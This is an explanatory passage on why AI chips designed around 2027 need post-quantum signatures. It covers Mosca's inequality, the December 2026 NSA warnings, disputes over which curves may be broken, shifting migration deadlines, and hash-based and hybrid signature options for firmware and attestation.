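Encrypted data is at risk before a code-breaking machine exists. An attacker can record it today and decrypt it years later, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA warns that adversaries are already doing this. For example, an attacker could record encrypted model weights on their way to a data center. Upgrading the encryption later would not protect that copy.

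A forged signature is useful only while someone still accepts the key. An attacker who learns to forge a chip maker's signature in 2036 can't use it against a chip that was scrapped in 2034. Signed records kept as evidence are a partial exception. Once a key is breakable, an attacker can fabricate a training log and pass it off as an old one, so the parties to an agreement would need a way to show when the real logs were made, for example by publishing each log's hash at the time.

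Because of this difference, companies upgraded encryption first. Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025) reports that post-quantum encryption had just reached a majority of the human traffic on its network, which carries a large share of the web. By December 2026 the figure was 73%, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloudflare accelerates full shift to post-quantum encryption amid AI-driven cracking fears*. Companies have hardly begun to upgrade signatures. Xataka's *Casi todo Internet ya cifra para la era cuántica* describes a test of 40 well-known websites in which 37 used post-quantum encryption and none used post-quantum signatures.

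As the date gets closer, forged signatures become a more urgent problem than leaks of old data, as Cloudflare (2026) argued in April after the elliptic-curve estimates from Google and Oratomic. An attacker who can forge signatures can log in to systems and use any automatic updater to install malicious code. The first quantum computers able to do this will probably be scarce and slow, so Cloudflare expects attackers to choose keys that stay valid for years, such as root certificates and the keys that sign software. A chip maker's root key also stays valid for years, which makes it a likely target.

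### Mosca's inequality and one generation of chips

Michele Mosca, who co-wrote the Global Risk Institute's survey of experts, expressed the timing problem as an inequality. There is a problem if:

X + Y > Z

X is the number of years the information must stay protected, Y is the number of years migration takes, and Z is the number of years until a CRQC exists. Suppose a company's data must stay secret for five years, and the company needs six years to replace its encryption. Data sent just before the switch must stay secret until year 11, so a CRQC in year 10 would expose it.

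Y is easy to underestimate. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. National Security Agency Issues Update on Quantum-Resistant Encryption* quotes an NSA estimate that new cryptography can take 20 years or more to reach every national security system. At that pace, a migration begun in 2026 would end in 2046 at the earliest. Surveyed experts put the chance of a CRQC within 15 years at 51% to 70%, and that period would end well before the migration did.

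For signatures, X is the number of years the last device with the old key stays in service. Suppose a company designs a generation of AI chips in 2027 with elliptic-curve keys that nobody can change afterwards. The company sells the chips until 2029, and the last ones stay in service until 2034. Y is 2 years, because vulnerable chips keep entering the market until 2029, and X is the 5 years after that.

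| A working attack exists from | Z, counted from 2027 | X + Y | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 9 years | 7 years | The last chips retire 2 years before the attack |
| 2031 | 4 years | 7 years | Attackers can forge signatures for the last 3 years of service |
| 2027, on ordinary computers | 0 years | 7 years | Attackers can forge signatures from the first sale |

The company could easily lose its two spare years in the first case. An AI-assisted advance worth 2.3 years, the upper limit for Oratomic's memory code, would leave a gap of about four months instead. The same would happen if owners kept their chips running a little longer than planned, which is likely where export controls make replacements hard to buy.

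In the second case, a slow machine would shorten the exposure without removing it. If the machine took 264 days to break a key, an attacker who started on January 1, 2031 would have the company's root key in late September. With Oratomic's smallest design, which needs about 900 days, the attacker would have it in June 2033. The attacker would have to break only one key if every chip accepts the same root key.

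In 2027 the company can still put a different key in the chips' design. By 2031 nobody could repair the chips. Regulators could order a recall, or verifiers could stop accepting the chips' attestations, but then they would no longer be able to monitor thousands of working processors.

### The warnings of December 2

The third row of the table became harder to dismiss on December 2, 2026, when the NSA urged owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. These systems carry classified or sensitive military and intelligence information. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the agency's warning that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust "may be difficult to update throughout a device's operational lifetime." The NSA says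 buyers who do not require quantum-resistant protection when they acquire equipment may have to replace the hardware later.

The agency therefore put firmware signatures and roots of trust among its priorities. Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Calls for “Immediate” Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* lists the other immediate actions, including an inventory of all public-key algorithms in use and replacement plans for equipment already in the field. New devices should also have enough memory and processing power to change algorithms later. iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration* adds that organizations need to reissue their certificates and re-sign their firmware with the new algorithms.

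CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that can't be fixed quickly. That advice does not suit governance hardware well. A chip that has to answer a distant verifier can't be cut off from the network, and if its key is broken, an attacker may have written the answers the verifier is monitoring.

The NSA issued the joint statement of the same day with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. They said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". IBTimes UK's *'Yes, It's a Big Deal'* paraphrases this as a threat that is neither immediate nor widespread, which is more reassuring than the original. The official wording also allows for an immediate threat to a few targets, which is what Mozilla's engineers are planning for.

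The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* reports that the government is bringing together AI developers, cloud providers, and chip designers and manufacturers. This could lead to common requirements for AI chips, but the joint statement contains no technical requirements or deadlines. The NSA's advisory has more detail, but it is aimed at national security systems and defense contractors, so operators of commercial AI data centers can ignore it.

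Eight companies supported the government in their own statement. *How "post-quantum security" could protect us from an AI nightmare* (Scribner, 2026) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. (Cybernews' *No longer a drill* adds SpaceX.) The companies called for faster adoption of the existing post-quantum standards and promised to help organizations and governments switch. They gave no details of the discoveries either.

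### What the companies and agencies have not disclosed

As of December 4, the public did not know which companies had made the discoveries, which cryptographic systems they affect or how the methods work. No one had said publicly whether the methods had recovered a real key or how much computing power an attack would need.

Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, said that his company had been briefed, that the matter was "a big deal" and that it was separate from Anthropic's lattice results. He advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Mozilla was not told the details, but its engineers understand that there has been a substantial advance in attacking at least one widely used public-key system, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers. They assume that a well-funded state may now be able to break that system.

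Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who used to lead security for the Go programming language, tried to work out the target from the NSA's advisory. Xataka reports that he looked at the algorithms the agency wants operators to find and mark as unapproved. The list includes 256-bit elliptic curves such as P-256 and the signature scheme EdDSA (usually the 256-bit version, Ed25519), but not RSA. Valsorda concluded that these curves are probably broken, or much weaker than cryptographers believed.

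This is a reasonable guess, but there is little evidence for it. Ryan Hurst, another security specialist, pointed out that the NSA dropped P-256 from its recommendations in 2015, and no attack on it has become public. That explains why P-256 is on the list, but not why EdDSA is. Matishak and Martin (2026) note in *Feds* that none of the listed algorithms was approved for national security systems anyway, and that the NSA does not describe any of them as broken or weakened. Mozilla chose to prefer the larger curve P-384 to the 256-bit ones, which fits Valsorda's theory, but its engineers may have drawn the same conclusion from the same list.

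Root.cz's *Objavili sa subexponenciálne útoky na diskrétny logaritmus na eliptických krivkách* describes a preprint in which researchers in Bochum claim a slightly faster attack on elliptic curves using ordinary computers. The preprint is not good evidence that P-256 is in danger, because nobody has reviewed it, it doesn't estimate how much computation a 256-bit curve would take, and it depends on a recent AI result in complexity theory that other researchers are still checking.

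A larger elliptic curve could protect chips designed now against considerably better classical attacks, but it gives little protection against a quantum computer. On ordinary computers, moving from a 256-bit curve to a 384-bit one raises the number of steps in the best general attack from 2¹²⁸ to 2¹⁹². The number of gates in Shor's algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the key length, so a key 1.5 times as long takes only about 3.4 times as many gates.

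This helps explain two pieces of official advice that seem to conflict. In November, the NSA, CISA and their Australian counterpart warned that larger traditional keys bring only marginal, short-lived gains, according to ExecutiveGov's *NSA, CISA, ASD Issue Vendor PQC Readiness Questions*. The December guidance still accepts 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that operators cannot yet upgrade.

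### Deadlines that moved

Quantum results moved several deadlines in the spring of 2026, and AI results moved at least one in December.

| Organization | Target | What it covers | Reason for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, spring 2026 | 2029 | Its own migration | Lower estimates for breaking elliptic curves |
| Cloudflare, April 2026 | 2029 | All products, including signatures | The same estimates |
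| Cloudflare, December 2026 | 2027 | All products, including signatures | The NSA's warning and AI advances |
| US national security systems | 2027 | New commercial purchases | Existing policy |
| US federal agencies | 2030 and 2031 | Key exchange, then signatures, in the most important systems | Executive order of June 2026 |
| Large UK organizations | 2035, with a plan by 2028 | Whole migration | Existing guidance |

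AI played a small part in the spring changes by helping to design the codes behind Oratomic's estimate. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare moves up its post-quantum deadline* (2026) quotes a warning from IBM's chief technology officer for quantum-safe products that attacks on a few very valuable targets could come as early as 2029.

ExecutiveGov's *NSA to Develop PQC Resources for National Security Systems* gives 2030 as the date for phasing out older national security equipment that cannot run the new algorithms. Accounts of the June order differ on the final deadline. Matishak and Martin report that agencies must meet the 2030 and 2031 dates for their most important systems and finish everything by 2035, while Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that the deadline moved from 2035 to 2030.

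Officials gave signatures an extra year because they assumed the attacker would need a quantum computer. Xataka points out that the extra year is lost if the attack runs on ordinary computers.

Cloudflare can meet an earlier date because it can change the software on its own servers. A chip maker that moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027 would have to finish a different design, and the chips it had already sold would remain unchanged. The US purchasing rule would bar a 2027 chip with fixed elliptic-curve keys from new national security systems, but it would not stop the company from selling the chip to everyone else.

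### Choosing a replacement that will last until 2034

Chip makers also have to decide what to replace elliptic curves with, and AI models are now being used to attack the replacements. Claude found the weakness that ended HAWK's candidacy, and the lattice algorithm published in November lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in the family that includes ML-DSA. The NSA has not changed its lattice standards and requires their largest versions, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, which are still the sensible default. But a company that builds only ML-DSA into read-only memory in 2027 is relying on nobody finding a practical attack on it before 2034.

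One answer is a hybrid of two signature schemes. The chip would run new firmware only if the firmware carried valid signatures from both, because a chip that accepts either one is only as secure as the weaker scheme. Vinod Vaikuntanathan recommends hybrids, and Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, advises companies to switch now without relying on the new schemes alone. (He works for ExpressVPN, which sells post-quantum connections.) The NSA and its partners want vendors to treat the combination of old and new schemes as temporary, because the old scheme gives no protection once a CRQC exists. For a chip that stays in service until 2034, two post-quantum schemes from different families would be a better pair.

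Another answer is to make the algorithm replaceable, which security specialists call cryptographic agility. In November the three agencies advised buyers to ask whether a product's firmware and startup process can accept post-quantum signatures without a new device. But an update that installs a new key in a root of trust must carry a signature that the chip already accepts, so the maker has to send it before anyone can forge the old signature. After that, an attacker can send an update too. The chip therefore needs at least one signature scheme that will stay secure for the chip's whole life.

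Hash-based signatures are the strongest candidates for that scheme. A hash function turns any message into a short fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the fingerprint. The simplest version works as follows:

1. The maker generates 256 pairs of random secret numbers, and publishes the hash of each number as the public key.
2. To sign a release, the maker computes its 256-bit fingerprint. For each bit, it reveals the first number of the corresponding pair if the bit is 0 and the second if it is 1.
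3. The chip hashes the 256 revealed numbers and compares the results with the public key.

With 32-byte numbers, a signature takes 8,192 bytes. Each key can safely sign only one message, because each further signature reveals more of the secrets, and enough signatures let an attacker forge new ones. Practical schemes shorten the signatures and combine many one-time keys in a tree. A tree with 20 levels holds about a million keys, and the chip needs to store only the tree's 32-byte root. The security depends only on the hash function, so there is no lattice or curve for an attacker to exploit.

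This suits firmware, because a company signs only a few releases a year and can keep count of the keys it has used. The NSA's suite already includes two such schemes, LMS and XMSS, for signing software and firmware. They are less suitable for attestation, because a chip may answer thousands of challenges a day and would have to keep an exact count through crashes and power cuts. Another version needs no count, but its signatures are larger and slower to produce.

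A company could therefore fix a hash-based key in read-only memory to protect firmware updates and use ML-DSA for attestation. If confidence in lattices fell, it could replace ML-DSA through an update. Each chip would have to prove its identity with the old attestation key when registering a new one, so the company would have to make the change early.

### AI's help with the migration

AI may also help defenders finish sooner. The best-documented case is the attack on HAWK, which Claude found before any standard or chip depended on the scheme. A weakness found at that stage wastes a few years of the designers' work, but if it had been found after manufacture, the owners of every affected device would have borne the consequences.

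AI could also help with the inventory. A language model can scan millions of lines of code, flag uses of RSA or elliptic curves, and draft replacement code and tests, but there is little public evidence of how much time this saves.

The state of the web suggests that deploying post-quantum cryptography is a bigger obstacle than writing the code. Firefox has supported post-quantum encryption since October 2024, yet Mozilla reports that it protects only 52% of the secure connections the browser starts, because many servers don't support the new algorithms. Cloudflare reports that only 18% of origin servers, which hold websites' own data, support them. Someone has to approve, test and pay for each server's upgrade, and many owners are waiting for a supplier. No publicly trusted authority was issuing certificates with post-quantum signatures as of early December.

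Hardware benefits even less from AI. An AI system that finds every elliptic-curve key in a chip within an hour still cannot change the keys stored in read-only memory. It is most useful before the design is final, when it could catch an old algorithm hidden in a component from an outside supplier. In the example above, catching the algorithm in 2027 would prevent all seven years of exposure, but catching it in 2030 would only inform the owners that their chips were vulnerable.

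### The case against haste

Several experts think the alarm of late 2026 went too far. Knodel argues that rumor and breathless commentary outpaced the evidence, and that there is plenty of time to continue the migration and change course if necessary. Nadim Kobeissi accepts that the NSA's warning strengthens the case for moving faster, but told Cybernews that it "does not justify panic" and that the claims about 256-bit curves are only a hypothesis. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, asked organizations with sensitive data to speed up but stay measured.

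A company that rushes may buy the wrong product, and the November guidance warns about vendors who sell post-quantum protection as an expensive extra. Rushing can also create new weaknesses. If a firmware team adopts hash-based signatures without a reliable way to track used keys, it may sign twice with the same key, and an attacker might then be able to forge signatures without a quantum computer.

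Money spent on cryptography also can't be spent on more ordinary defenses. Sharon Goldberg, a product director at Cloudflare, asked why attackers would use a quantum computer when they can still exploit unpatched flaws and employees who click on malicious links. Similarly, someone who wants to defeat an AI chip's location check in 2027 would probably try to extract a key from a single chip or bribe a data center operator.

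These objections are convincing for systems that their operators can change later. A bank that waits six months for the companies to publish their discoveries can still update its servers, and may make a better choice because it waited, although data recorded in the meantime stays exposed. The objections are weaker for a chip whose design becomes final in 2027, because its maker cannot correct a wrong choice after the sale. Adding a hash-based signature check to the chip's startup code would take some memory and engineering time, even if the warnings turn out to be exaggerated.
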